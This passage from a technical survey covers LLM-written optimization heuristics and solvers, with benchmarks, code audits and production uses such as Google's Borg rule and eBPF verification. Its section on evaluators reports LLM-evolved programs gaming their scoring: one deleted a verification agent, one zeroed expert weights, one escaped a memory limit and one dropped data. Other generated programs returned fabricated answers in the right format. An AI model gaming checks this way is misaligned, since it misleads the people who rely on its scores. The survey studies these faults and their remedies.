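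Without the library, the model's code can use only the latest reading, and the savings fall to about $2.74, well below those of unconstrained search. On this problem, the restriction alone therefore appears to have reduced savings, and the library more than made up for the loss. The researchers suggest that a smaller search space also helped, since every change the model made was to the decision rather than to bookkeeping. They didn't test unconstrained search with the library, so the two effects can't be separated. The published comparison also appears to rest on one search per method, and results can vary a great deal between searches.

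In the multi-region version of the problem, where Vulcan's interface splits the decision between two functions, it saved about 7 percent less than unconstrained search. This gap is a direct but rough measure of how much performance is lost when an interface doesn't fit the problem.

For caching, the researchers generated a separate rule for each of 32 combinations of workload and cache settings and compared them with nine established methods. Vulcan's rule was the best in two cases and among the top three in 13. Removing the library changed results by only 0.84 percentage points on average. A cache makes decisions so often that elaborate statistics are too slow to be worthwhile, and the search's time limit discouraged them. On average, the rules took about 13 times as long to run as FIFO, a difference that miss rates don't measure.

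### VRPAgent's benchmarks

Berto and colleagues compared VRPAgent with SISRs, a hand-written routing method from 2020 that also removes customers and puts them back. Both ran on one processor core, for 60 seconds on problems with 500 customers, 120 seconds with 1,000 and 240 seconds with 2,000. The table shows how VRPAgent's average cost differed from that of SISRs. For the problem with optional customers, the cost also accounts for the prizes.

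| Problem | 500 customers | 1,000 customers | 2,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | −0.12% | −0.19% | −0.11% |
| Time windows | −0.24% | −0.33% | −0.33% |
| Optional customers | −0.09% | −0.21% | −0.32% |

VRPAgent did better than SISRs in all nine cases, although the LLM developed VRPAgent's rules only on problems with 500 customers. The differences are small, and a company spending $10 million a year on driving would save $33,000 at best, but SISRs is already so good that any consistent improvement is notable. At 500 customers, a neural network called NDS, which needs a graphics processor, did slightly better than VRPAgent on all three problems.

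These results come from the best of ten development runs per problem. Berto and colleagues chose the best run using a separate set of problems, so luck on the test problems did not affect the choice. But a company that ran the process only once should expect worse results, and the results table doesn't show how much worse. Of the six LLMs they tried in the same framework, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model gpt-oss produced rules that beat the hand-written baseline. A run of half the usual length cost nearly $20 with Gemini and under $2 with gpt-oss.

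VRPAgent's lead over earlier LLM-based methods is far larger. On the capacity problem with 500 customers, routes from two of them, EoH and ReEvo, cost 25 and 21 percent more than those from SISRs. With time windows and 2,000 customers, EoH's routes cost 47 percent more. This gap is weak evidence for the correctness-enforcing framework, because the earlier methods build one set of routes in under a second and stop, while VRPAgent spends one to four minutes improving its routes. Even a mediocre search would gain a lot in that time.

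Berto and colleagues also tested a version of ReEvo that searches for as long as VRPAgent. On the capacity problem with 500 customers, its deficit fell from 21 percent to 10 percent, so running time accounts for roughly half of the original difference there. The rest doesn't measure the effect of the constraint, because this version uses a different search, modeled on how ants find paths. The earlier methods also have the LLM write short functions, so the comparison is largely between different surrounding programs.

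A cleaner comparison keeps VRPAgent's search and swaps only the rules, so any difference in performance must come from the rules. Berto and colleagues rewrote the expert-written removal and ordering rules of SISRs to run inside VRPAgent's search, and on all three problems the generated rules overtook the SISRs rules during development. The result appears only as a graph, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state. This is good evidence that an LLM can write better rules than experts within a fixed interface. It doesn't show whether a wider interface would have produced even better results, and VRPAgent has no version in which the model could also rewrite the search.

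### Rules inside an exact solver

A routing search returns the best routes it has found, but some solvers continue until they prove that no better answer exists. Many of them work on *mixed-integer linear programs*, problems with linear costs and constraints in which some quantities must be whole numbers. In a method called *branch and bound*, the solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy. If the answer is to open 2.5 warehouses, it splits the problem into one part with at most 2 and another with at least 3, and repeats this within each part. It discards any part that can't contain a better answer than the best one found so far.

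The solver can split on any fractional quantity, and a good choice can leave far fewer parts to examine. It can also add *cuts*, constraints that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Two groups have had LLMs write the rules for these choices inside SCIP, an open-source solver. A bad rule should only make the solver slower, as long as the generated code sticks to the decisions assigned to it.

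*MILP-Evo* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) evolved a separate pair of rules for each of four kinds of problem, one rule for choosing cuts and one for splitting. It evolved the rules using only easy examples, then tested them on larger ones. The table gives mean solving times in seconds, with the generated rules first and SCIP's default settings second. A run that did not finish within an hour counts as 3,600 seconds.

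| Problem | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set (choosing points in a network with no two connected) | 2.6 / 14.8 | 59 / 378 | 806 / 3,156 |
| Auctions (choosing compatible bids) | 0.8 / 3.6 | 12 / 45 | 382 / 308 |
| Set cover (choosing groups that include everything) | 9.0 / 14.2 | 167 / 274 | 2,896 / 2,956 |
| Facility location (choosing which sites to open) | 35.7 / 38.3 | 266 / 305 | 762 / 675 |

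The generated rules were faster than SCIP's defaults at every easy and medium problem size. They were 24 percent slower on the hard auction problems and 13 percent slower on the hard facility problems. On the hard independent-set problems, however, SCIP solved all 50 within an hour using the generated rules, compared with 18 using its defaults.

*Evo-B&B* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired the splitting rule with a rule for which part to examine next. The generated rules had the lowest mean time of ten methods in six of twelve settings. On hard facility problems they took 419 seconds, compared with 1,188 for default SCIP. On hard auctions they took 1,011 seconds, compared with 293 for default SCIP, although they were more than twice as fast as default SCIP on easy auctions. During development, each candidate rule ran on ten easy problems with a limit of 60 seconds, so the selection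 process didn't penalize rules that slow down on harder problems. The framework can't detect this slowdown either. A company would have to test the rules on problems of realistic size and keep the default rules wherever those are faster.

Both groups also varied how much the LLM wrote. On hard independent-set problems, Nie and colleagues measured about 2,500 seconds when the model wrote either rule alone. Combining the best separately developed rules reduced this to 2,299 seconds, and developing the two together reduced it to 806. On medium set-cover problems, Chen and colleagues measured 80 seconds for rules developed together and 243 for the separately developed pair, which was slower than the splitting rule alone, at 153. When two decisions affect each other, an interface that makes the model handle them separately can lead to slower solving.

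A wider interface doesn't always help. When Nie and colleagues also let the model write three other parts of the solver, they found no consistent improvement.

A smaller drawback of the interface is that the LLM often breaks its requirements during development. About 20 percent of the 1,377 candidates in *MILP-Evo* failed at first, for example by returning an invalid result code. Showing the LLM the error and asking it to repair the code while keeping the underlying idea raised the share of working candidates from 80 to 96 percent. Without this repair step, the final rules for hard independent-set problems took 2,615 seconds instead of 806.

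Rewarding speed is also risky when the generated code has access to the whole solver. Nie and colleagues score a candidate by its mean solving time, provided that SCIP reports every answer as optimal. They record each answer's objective value, but the score does not compare it with a known optimum. A rule that improperly added a constraint could let SCIP quickly solve an easier problem and report the answer as optimal. Nothing suggests that this happened, and comparing the objective values with those from default SCIP would rule it out on the test problems.

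### Agents that write the whole solver

In 2025, the evidence favored giving LLMs small parts of a program to write. HeuriGym tested nine models on writing complete heuristic programs for nine problems, and the best models scored about 0.6 on a scale where experts score 1. The score combines how often the programs give valid answers with how good those answers are. CO-Bench, also from 2025, tested LLM agents against established algorithms on 36 problems. In October, Berto and colleagues concluded that LLM-written heuristics for vehicle routing still fell short of human experts' heuristics, partly because they lacked a solid framework.

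Newer models have produced different results. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent, Claude Code, write entire solvers for factory scheduling. In a *job shop*, each job must visit a series of machines in a given order, and each machine can handle one job at a time. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Their main problem has 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, and every job visits every machine. The best known schedule took 533,080 time units. No schedule can be shorter than 522,298 units, the length of the longest job.

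The agent worked on this problem without human help in sixteen sessions, six with Claude Opus 5 and ten with Claude Sonnet 5. Fifteen sessions produced a valid schedule, and five of those schedules beat the previous best. The best schedule took 527,000 units, and the session that produced it lasted 102 minutes and cost about $10.

In the winning session, the agent began conventionally, building a schedule of 593,321 units and writing four programs to shorten it, but these only shortened it to 592,865. After 42 minutes, it instead fixed a target finishing time and gave each operation a window of permitted starting times. Suppose a job consists of a 3-hour operation followed by a 4-hour one, and the target is 9 hours. The job has 2 hours to spare, so the first operation can start between hours 0 and 2 and the second between hours 3 and 5. If both start within their windows, the job meets the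 target.

The new program placed all the operations inside their windows and allowed them to overlap on the machines. It then moved operations until none overlapped, lowered the target and started again. Four minutes after the change of approach, a first version had found a schedule of 540,999 units.

A framework like VRPAgent's would have excluded this method, because the framework's guarantee depends on keeping the solution valid after every round, and the agent's program spends nearly all its time on schedules that break the rules. A designer could build a framework around overlapping schedules, but would first need the idea that the agent had after 42 minutes. This is probably the clearest example so far of what can be lost by using a fixed framework.

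The agents' schedules still had to pass a fixed checker. For each kind of problem, Albrecht and colleagues used a separate checker instead of the ones the agents wrote. It shared no code with the solvers, and they tested it on deliberately corrupted schedules. Such a checker is enough to guarantee valid schedules, whoever wrote the search code.

Albrecht and colleagues also found problems in earlier research. They proved new lower limits on the finishing time for a version of the problem in which robots carry jobs between machines. Eleven published finishing times are below these limits, so no valid schedule for the public problem files can achieve them. Two other published schedules assign an operation to a machine that can't perform it. Some of the eleven results may come from different versions of the files, but this is hard to check because ten of them belong to one learning-based method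 published without schedules.

Albrecht and colleagues ran the agent's program unchanged on the original problem and nine similar ones. They compared it with two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, using the same computer and running time. With 16 cores and 30 minutes, the program's schedules were on average 0.53 percent longer than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 percent for CP Optimizer and 3.30 percent for Hexaly. On all ten problems, the worst of the program's three runs beat the best run of either solver. The program came from the best of sixteen sessions, but that selection can't explain its success on the nine problems it had not seen.

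The commercial products are general tools that ran with standard models and default settings, while the agent had tailored its program to one family of problems. That is a fair comparison for a company deciding what to use, as long as the company also counts development costs, but it doesn't compare a constrained model with an unconstrained one.

However, on 21 of the problems with transport robots, earlier results based on CP Optimizer beat the agents' results in 20 cases and matched them in one. The agent had designed its search for problems where the robots are the bottleneck, but in these 21 the machines are the bottleneck.

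Results also varied widely between sessions. On one problem with a choice of machines for each operation, twelve sessions produced schedules of 404 to 479 units, with a median of 418. The previous best known schedule took 412, so agents appear to beat the record if you look only at the best session, but not if you look at a typical one.

### Measuring the cost of constraint

The main comparisons differ in what they hold equal.

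| Comparison | Same model? | Same development budget? | Same running time? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan's narrow function and evolutionary loop | Yes | Yes, 50 rounds | Not reported | Little besides the freedom itself |
| Vulcan and unconstrained search, on renting computers | Yes | Yes, 100 rounds | Same simulated jobs | Only Vulcan has the library of statistics |
| VRPAgent and EoH or ReEvo | Not stated | Not stated | No | The kind of search |
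| VRPAgent's rules and hand-written rules in the same search | People wrote one set | Not comparable | Yes | Nothing in the surrounding code |
| Agent-written job-shop solver and commercial solvers | People wrote the commercial solvers | Not comparable | Yes | The whole method |

Only the two Vulcan comparisons vary the model's freedom while keeping the model and the development budget the same. The very narrow interface lost most of the possible improvement, while the wider one with a library beat unconstrained search on one problem and lost slightly on another. Both comparisons used models from 2025. Claude Opus 5 and its successors may make fewer of the mistakes that spoiled the unconstrained rules and may also make better use of freedom. Either change would make constrained search perform worse relative to unconstrained search.

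An experiment with current models could give the same LLM one routing problem with four levels of freedom. At the first level, the LLM would write only the removal and ordering rules. At the second it would also write the repair step, at the third the whole search, and at the fourth any program it chose. Every version would need the same development budget, in money or tokens, and the same running time on the same computer. If some versions come with a library of useful functions, the others should have it too, or the experiment would repeat the ambiguity in Vulcan's result.

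One independent checker would test every final answer. The evaluator would also have to use it during development, so that no version could gain by dropping customers. The researchers should record how often each version fails the check, since a free agent that produces excellent routes nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time may be less useful than a steady one. The test problems should include some much larger than those used in development, because the rules for SCIP ran into trouble on larger problems.

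The experiment would also need many runs at each level. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups requires about 16*s*²/*d*² runs in each, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. The twelve scheduling sessions that ended between 404 and 479 have a standard deviation of about 21 units, partly because four of them stopped early. Detecting a difference of 10 units, or about 2.4 percent, would therefore take roughly 70 sessions at each level. At $10 a session, four levels would cost about $2,800 for a single problem.

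## Code audits: faults that tests and solvers let through

A benchmark score measures how often generated programs fail, but someone has to read the code to find out why. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* contains the most detailed audit of this kind. Many of the audited programs used a reliable solver for the search, and some of those still returned wrong answers.

### One hundred problems, three ways to build a solver

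The researchers gave GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 written descriptions of 100 problems, such as scheduling bus drivers or packing squares. For each problem, each LLM had to write a program that would work on any instance, meaning any set of input data. The results cover only 2,565 of the benchmark's 4,577 instances because the researchers left out those that their reference solver could not settle within 256 seconds.

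Each LLM built its programs in three ways:

- in plain Python, writing the whole algorithm itself;
- in Python with OR-Tools, Google's optimization library, which includes a constraint solver;
- in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints, with the same solver.

A *constraint solver* takes a list of variables, the rules their values must satisfy and, if needed, a quantity to minimize, then searches for suitable values. A solver is *sound* if every answer it returns satisfies all the rules it received.

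The LLMs also wrote each program twice. One prompt asked only for a correct solver, while the other also asked for heuristics to speed up the search. If a program crashed, returned output in the wrong format or was too slow on a harder instance, the LLM had up to four chances to repair it. These tests did not cover whether the answers were right, which was checked afterwards with a reference checker.

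The table gives the results for the plain prompt. The first figure is the share of instances solved correctly, and the second is the share of returned answers that were wrong.

| Model | Python | Python with OR-Tools | MiniZinc with OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% / 39.1% | 43.9% / 16.1% | 30.0% / 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% / 18.8% | 70.2% / 10.7% | 52.2% / 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% / 14.4% | 71.6% / 12.2% | 54.4% / 7.5% |

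The solver made wrong answers less common, but 7 to 16 percent of answers were still wrong. The answers from MiniZinc programs were the most reliable, but these programs produced answers much less often. The researchers attribute the lower answer rate to the LLMs' weaker command of MiniZinc, since the solver was the same.

### A sound solver with the wrong constraints

A solver enforces only the constraints it is given. Take the town with four customers, where each van can carry 10 units and the best plan covers 24 blocks. If an LLM omitted the capacity limit, the solver would load 18 units onto one van, send it to all four customers on a 16-block route, and prove that this plan is optimal.

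The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the LLM wrote a limit of 9 units instead of 10, the solver would return a plan that costs 28 and report it as optimal too. An independent checker would reject the overloaded van, but it would accept the more expensive plan because every route in it is valid.

To see what had gone wrong in practice, the researchers read the plain-prompt programs for Python with OR-Tools. They concentrated on the 12 problems with the most answers that contradicted the reference constraints, which covered almost 90 percent of such answers. Every error they traced came from translating the description into constraints. They found four causes:

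- *Dropped constraints* (38 percent). The descriptions list four to ten rules, and the LLM left out one or two. The solver then reported success on the incomplete problem, so no error message prompted a repair.
- *Output conventions* (36 percent). In a kidney exchange problem, all three LLMs showed that a person had no match by listing that person as their own partner, but the checker did not accept this notation.
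- *Familiar problems* (16 percent). Two of the LLMs made a traveling purchaser visit every city, as in the traveling salesman problem, although the purchaser may skip cities.
- *Special values* (10 percent). In a problem about a journey with limited fuel, a cost of 0 means that a move is free. GPT-5.3-Codex took it to mean that there is no road.

The second and fourth causes are partly the fault of the descriptions, which often did not state the convention. When three different LLMs make the same choice about notation, it is hard to say they misunderstood the problem. The error rates in the table therefore somewhat overstate how often the LLMs got the substance wrong. But companies' data also contains undocumented conventions, so the same mistakes could easily occur outside a benchmark.

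The plain Python programs had these faults and bugs in their search code. Some returned made-up answers when the search was too difficult. For a problem about packing squares without overlaps, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that placed every square in the same corner if there were more than 34 of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar fallback for a chessboard puzzle, with a comment to "hope for the best". Such answers have the right format, so they passed the tests during development.

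### Asking for speed

The prompt that asked for heuristics changed the two stronger LLMs' share of correct answers by less than four percentage points in either direction. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and OR-Tools in Python, correct answers fell from 43.9 to 36.5 percent of instances, and the share of returned answers that were wrong doubled to 32.2 percent. The version written for speed wasn't reliably faster either. In the two Python settings, it was slower on 40 to 63 percent of the instances that both versions solved.

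The researchers identified six code patterns that might explain the losses. The last two columns below show how many programs had their share of correct answers fall or rise by at least five percentage points compared with the plain version, calculated from the percentages published for each LLM.

| Pattern | Setting | Share of programs | Fell | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on variables that the LLM did not prove | Python with OR-Tools | 13.5% | 5 | 8 |
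| Equivalent constraints that the solver handles less well | Python with OR-Tools | 4.0% | 4 | 3 |
| A candidate answer computed in advance | Python with OR-Tools | 19.5% | 6 | 11 |
| An incomplete search instead of a complete one | Python | 16.2% | 7 | 8 |
| A fixed target instead of a minimum | MiniZinc | 0.7% | 1 | 0 |
| Many redundant constraints | MiniZinc | 29.1% | 18 | 20 |

In an example of the rarest pattern, a bus company wants to cover its timetable with as few shifts as possible, and the input includes a lower limit on that number. GPT-5.3-Codex assumed the limit was achievable and set the solver to find a schedule with exactly that many shifts. If the limit is 7 and the true minimum is 9, no such schedule exists. Correctness fell from 0.75 to 0.083.

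The incomplete search appeared in a puzzle about filling a square so that its rows, columns and diagonals have different, consecutive sums. For small squares, the plain program tried every arrangement. The faster program dropped that step and aimed 85 percent of its changes at the lines that looked worst. This probably left it stuck in near-solutions, and correctness fell from 0.826 to 0.087.

Redundant constraints can help a solver rule out possibilities early, but they also take time to process. For a puzzle about connecting pairs of points with paths, the MiniZinc model grew from 40 lines to 156. On most instances, the solver could not load it within the time limit, and correctness fell from 1.00 to 0.

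Replacing constraints with equivalent ones can have a similar effect. For the chessboard puzzle in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had made up answers, one OR-Tools program written for speed modelled the knight's route as a circuit over the whole board, including squares the knight never visits. It timed out at the 38th instance, while the plain program had solved instances up to the 52nd in at most 14 seconds each.

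A program can safely give the solver a candidate answer as a hint, because the solver can discard it, but forcing the solver to use that answer is risky. In a problem about a knight visiting every square of a board, GPT-5.3-Codex found a tour by its own method and forced the solver to use it. The tour was valid, so correctness rose from 0.067 to 0.567, but a faulty tour would have excluded every correct answer.

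The researchers' main example of an unproved limit comes from a printing problem. A printing template has *S* slots, each holding one design, and every pressing prints one copy of each slot. The aim is to fill all orders with as few pressings as possible. With *P* pressings the printer makes *SP* copies, so if the orders total *D*, there are *SP* − *D* spare copies. GPT-5.3-Codex had the program try different values of *P* and limit the copies of design *i* from any template to the number ordered, *d*ᵢ, plus all the spare copies. Correctness fell from 1.00 to 0.43. The researchers attribute the drop to the limit, which they say fails when most of the spare copies have to be of one design.

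That explanation is doubtful. If every order has to be filled, the other designs need at least *D* − *d*ᵢ copies, which leaves design *i* with at most

*SP* − (*D* − *d*ᵢ) = *d*ᵢ + (*SP* − *D*).

This is exactly the limit in the program. With 4 slots, 110 pressings and orders of 250 and 150, there are 40 spare copies, so the first design can reach at most 290, by taking all of them. The limit cannot exclude a valid plan, so something else probably caused the failure. For example, solving the problem again for each value of *P* may have taken too long, and the scoring counts a timeout as a failure.

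The researchers call the general pattern a *heuristic trap*, but the counts in the table suggest that it is possible rather than typical. Among 240 matches, correctness fell in 41 and rose in 50. Unproved limits were associated with an average loss of 6.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and an average gain of 2.8 points for GPT-5.3-Codex. The study supports having LLMs state the variables, constraints and objective, and separately checking any optimization they add. This advice does not depend on the explanation of the printing example.

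### Valid answers that are very poor

A heuristic with correct constraints can still give a poor answer. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, October 2025) studies a Microsoft heuristic for routing data through a network. The heuristic sends each small demand along the shortest path, then routes the large demands optimally in the remaining capacity.

In one of their examples, points 1, 2 and 3 are joined in a row by links that can each carry 100 units. A longer path from 1 to 3 can carry 50. The network has to send 100 units from 1 to 2, 100 from 2 to 3 and 50 from 1 to 3. The heuristic puts the 50-unit demand on the short path, which uses half the capacity of both links, so only 150 units get through. Sending that demand along the longer path would deliver all 250. Neither plan overloads a link, so a capacity checker would accept both.

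FunSearch scores candidates on random samples, which can easily miss such cases. Karimi and colleagues built Robusta, which uses an analysis tool to find inputs where the original heuristic does badly. An LLM turns explanations of those failures into suggestions, and the system develops separate heuristics for different kinds of input.

The test used 1,500 inputs that the LLM had not seen and compared each heuristic's largest shortfall from the optimum with that of Microsoft's heuristic. FunSearch's largest shortfall was 14 percent of Microsoft's, and Robusta's was 0.5 percent of Microsoft's, 28 times smaller than FunSearch's. The average shortfall also improved, and running times were about the same. The bad cases explain only part of the improvement. In a separate test, developing a different heuristic for each kind of input reduced the largest shortfall by a factor of about 13 compared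 with using a single heuristic.

The "worst case" is only the worst of the tested inputs. The analysis tool requires a mathematical model of the heuristic, and the researchers had one only for Microsoft's, so the generated heuristics may do badly on inputs that weren't tested. The gain was also much smaller on a larger network with 196 nodes, where the worst shortfall fell from 46 to 27 percent.

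### Evaluators that reward the fault

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had LLMs repeatedly rewrite parts of computer systems while an evaluator, usually a simulator, scored each version. They call this AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS). The method often worked well, but in some cases the evaluator gave high scores to programs that had become worse.

One project used an LLM to improve a team of LLM agents that write software together. The evaluator took points off for several kinds of failure, including failures of verification. When the LLM was free to change which agents were on the team, it removed the agent that did verification, so there were no verification failures left to count. The team's success rate fell to 30 percent, compared with 53 percent for the previous version and 40 percent for the original team.

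In a longer paper two months later, *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported three more cases. One program had to balance work across the *experts* of an AI model, the specialized parts that share its computation. It achieved an excellent balance by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight. Another escaped a memory limit. A third appeared to cut the cost of sending data between cloud providers by 90 percent, but it had left out some of the data.

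According to *SIRIS* (2026), the simulator's scores also guide which designs the LLM explores next, so these faults can spread the same way as the under-reported memory use in *Vulcan*.

### When the checker is another model

A second LLM could check for mistranslations by comparing the description with the code. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* for vehicles that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. One LLM turns a written description of the area into coordinates. Dionysos, a program for designing control systems, then computes how to steer the vehicle.

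Dionysos's formal guarantees apply only to the coordinates it receives. If the description puts the edge of an obstacle at 6 and the code puts it at 5.5, the vehicle may hit the part the code omits. The second LLM checks for such differences and prompts the first to correct them.

The researchers tested the system on 60 descriptions of 20 areas. An LLM that planned the route directly succeeded on 7. Using an LLM for the coordinates and Dionysos for the route raised this to 34, and adding the second LLM raised it to 39. The second LLM also blocked all but a few of the remaining faulty programs. The increase from 34 to 39 is small and could partly be chance, since LLM outputs vary between runs.

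Bayat and colleagues allowed only two rounds of correction. In longer loops, the first LLM sometimes produced code that was still wrong but looked valid to the checker. They do not report how often this happened, but some such cases are likely even if the first LLM learns nothing from the feedback. If the checker misses each faulty program with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* faulty programs gets through is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* = 0.1, this is 19 percent for two attempts and 65 percent for ten.

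A fixed program that adds up the load on each van rejects an overloaded van on every attempt. An LLM that judges whether code "matches" a description is not a fixed framework in this sense, even if its instructions never change.

LLMs have also proved unreliable at scoring programs. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a search for new mathematical constructions in which an LLM gave inconsistent scores for part of each candidate's quality. Giving these scores little weight left bad candidates unpenalized, while giving them a lot of weight let candidates with lucky scores mislead the search. The paper suggests using LLMs to filter out cheating programs instead. That may work better, but if the filter sometimes makes mistakes, repeated attempts can still get a cheating program through.

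### Which remedies would have helped

The table lists the most suitable remedy for each fault and whether the researchers tested it.

| Fault | Remedy | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint or made-up answer | Independent checker for every answer | Only to score finished programs |
| Unstated convention for inputs or outputs | Fuller specification | No |
| Unproved limit, forced candidate or fixed target | Interface that keeps such additions apart from the constraints | No |
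| Slow or redundant constraints | Comparison with the plain version on realistic instances | Partly: each program had a speed test on one harder instance |
| Incomplete search | Interface that leaves the search to a solver | Yes: non-optimal answers almost disappeared |
| Poor results on unusual inputs | Evaluator that includes bad cases | Yes, in Robusta |
| Experts with zero weight | Fuller specification: every expert gets at least one copy | The researchers added this rule but give no separate results |
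| Escaped memory limit or missing data | Interface that allows edits to only part of the file | Partly: the researchers observed fewer exploits but give no counts |
| Removed verification agent | Evaluator that measures completed tasks | No: the researchers measured this only afterwards |
| LLM checker that accepts faulty code | Fixed checker and structured input | No: the researchers limited the number of attempts |

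An independent checker would also have caught the missing data. *AIChilles* (2026), which looks for hidden weaknesses in programs that LLMs have evolved, describes an evaluator for this kind of task that requires a complete path for every destination and every part of the data. The editing restriction would stop the LLM from removing a memory limit elsewhere in the file, but the code it can edit may still produce bad output.

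The interface for constraint solvers needs more thought, because OR-Tools enforces the problem's rules and any limits that the LLM added for speed in the same way. The framework could require two functions, one for the rules and one for the added limits. Fixed code could then solve small instances with and without the added limits and compare the costs. A difference would reveal a harmful limit, such as the bus company's fixed target. Equal costs would not prove that the limits are safe on larger instances, and the comparison would not detect a rule missing from the first function.

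### How common the faults are

Audits like these cannot show how often the same faults occur in other generated programs. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* chose the 12 problems for its closest reading because they had the most errors. Its search for the six patterns covered all the problems but was deliberately conservative, so it may have missed other forms of the same mistakes. The programs came from three LLMs, mostly in a single attempt with a few repairs. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a long evolutionary search has more chances to find a loophole.

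The ADRS researchers come closest to an estimate. They had an LLM classify 420 records of failures. About a third were crashes or exhausted budgets, and about half were searches that stopped making progress. Roughly a sixth were programs that ran but had flaws, including exploiting the evaluator, overfitting, ignoring constraints and making only trivial changes. These are shares of failures rather than of all programs, and an LLM may not recognize an exploit that fooled the evaluator.

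A company could estimate the share of its own programs that have such faults by having someone read a random sample, including programs with good scores and no visible problems. It would need a large sample to rule out rare faults. If reviewers read 100 programs and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, even if they never missed a fault.

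## Systems in use and reported accidents

Faults too rare to turn up in a review of 100 programs can still appear once a company uses the code. One of the clearest public examples of generated code in production is a short rule that Google uses to run its data centers.

### A scheduling rule at Google

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite whole files of code. Google used an early version of this system to improve Borg's rule for choosing a machine for each job.

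The new rule fits in seven lines. It calculates the share *x* of a machine's free processors and the share *y* of its free memory that the job would take, and returns the score

−(*x* + *y* + *x*/*y* + *y*/*x*).

Borg tends to choose machines with high scores, although it weighs other objectives too. The last two terms have a minimum sum of 2, when *x* equals *y*, so the rule favors machines where the job would use the same fraction of each free resource. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, a machine with 8 processors and 32 GB free scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would leave it with 72 GB of memory and only 2 processors to use it.

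Borg's fixed code first finds the machines that are available and able to run the job, and the rule only ranks those. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the decisions "effectively correct by construction". As with the cap sets, even a useless rule would produce valid assignments. The rule would divide by zero if a job needed no memory, and Novikov and colleagues don't explain in their white paper how Borg handles this.

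Valid assignments can still leave a job without a machine. For example, two machines might each have 10 GB free when jobs of 5, 5 and 10 GB arrive in that order. A rule that puts the first two jobs on different machines makes the third wait, although all three would have fit if the first two had shared a machine. The design can't prevent this, so Google had to test the rule. AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator that used past workloads, and the researchers tried the best one on recent workloads that had not been used for scoring. They installed it everywhere only after it beat the existing rule.

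Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that it had been in production for more than a year. The saving is Google's own figure, and the white paper doesn't explain how the company measured it or how much it varied. Neither source mentions an invalid assignment, but Google might not publish one, so the filter in Borg is a better reason to trust the assignments than the lack of reported failures.

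AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for splitting large matrix multiplications into blocks during the training of Google's Gemini models. The block size affects how fast a multiplication runs but not the underlying mathematics. The rule made these multiplications 23 percent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for the company's infrastructure. It also reported that the logistics company FM Logistic had improved its routing by 10.4 percent and saved more than 15,000 kilometers a year. The update gives no new figure for Borg and doesn't specify which checks apply to the newer rules.

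### Checking programs before they enter the kernel

The Linux kernel can load small programs from its users through *eBPF*. A faulty program in the kernel could crash the whole machine, so a fixed *verifier* examines each one first. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier checks that a program is memory safe, has bounded control flow and terminates on every input. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, it rejects a program that tries to read outside its stack, the small area where the program keeps temporary data.

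The verifier follows every path through a program and tracks the range of values each variable can have. This makes it reject some safe programs. For example, a program might write two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes *n* bytes, and the program limits the second to the remaining 800 − *n*, so both always fit. The verifier tracks only that each length is between 0 and 800. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600 and rejects the program.

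*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers made to safe programs just so the verifier would accept them. In 27 cases they split a program into smaller ones, and in 9 they worked around verifier bugs.

Earlier research cited in *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that bugs can also make the verifier accept unsafe programs. Besides the verifier, the trusted base includes the compiler that produces machine code and the kernel functions that a program calls while running. Most of the vulnerabilities in the paper's collection were in these kernel functions. A program can therefore pass a sound check and still trigger a fault in the kernel code it calls.

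A proof checker can also have bugs. Some researchers have proposed that users supply proofs for safe programs that the verifier would otherwise reject. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker for such proofs, some of which would let unsafe programs into the kernel. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct in Lean, but it still relies on the verifier to generate the right statements to prove.

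### When a loaded scheduler stalls

The kernel's scheduler decides which task each processor runs next. Since version 6.12, users have been able to replace it with an eBPF program through the *sched_ext* framework. The verifier can stop such a program from corrupting memory, but it doesn't check that every task gets a turn, so a scheduler that put a task in a queue and never took it out could pass.

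As a further protection, the kernel treats the scheduler's choice of processor as a hint and ignores an invalid one, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*. Vernet (2022), in *sched_ext*, introduced a *watchdog* for forgotten tasks. Each task has a record of when it became ready to run, and the watchdog regularly scans these records. If a task has waited too long, the kernel removes the scheduler and returns all tasks to the default one. The kernel does the same if the watchdog gets stuck.

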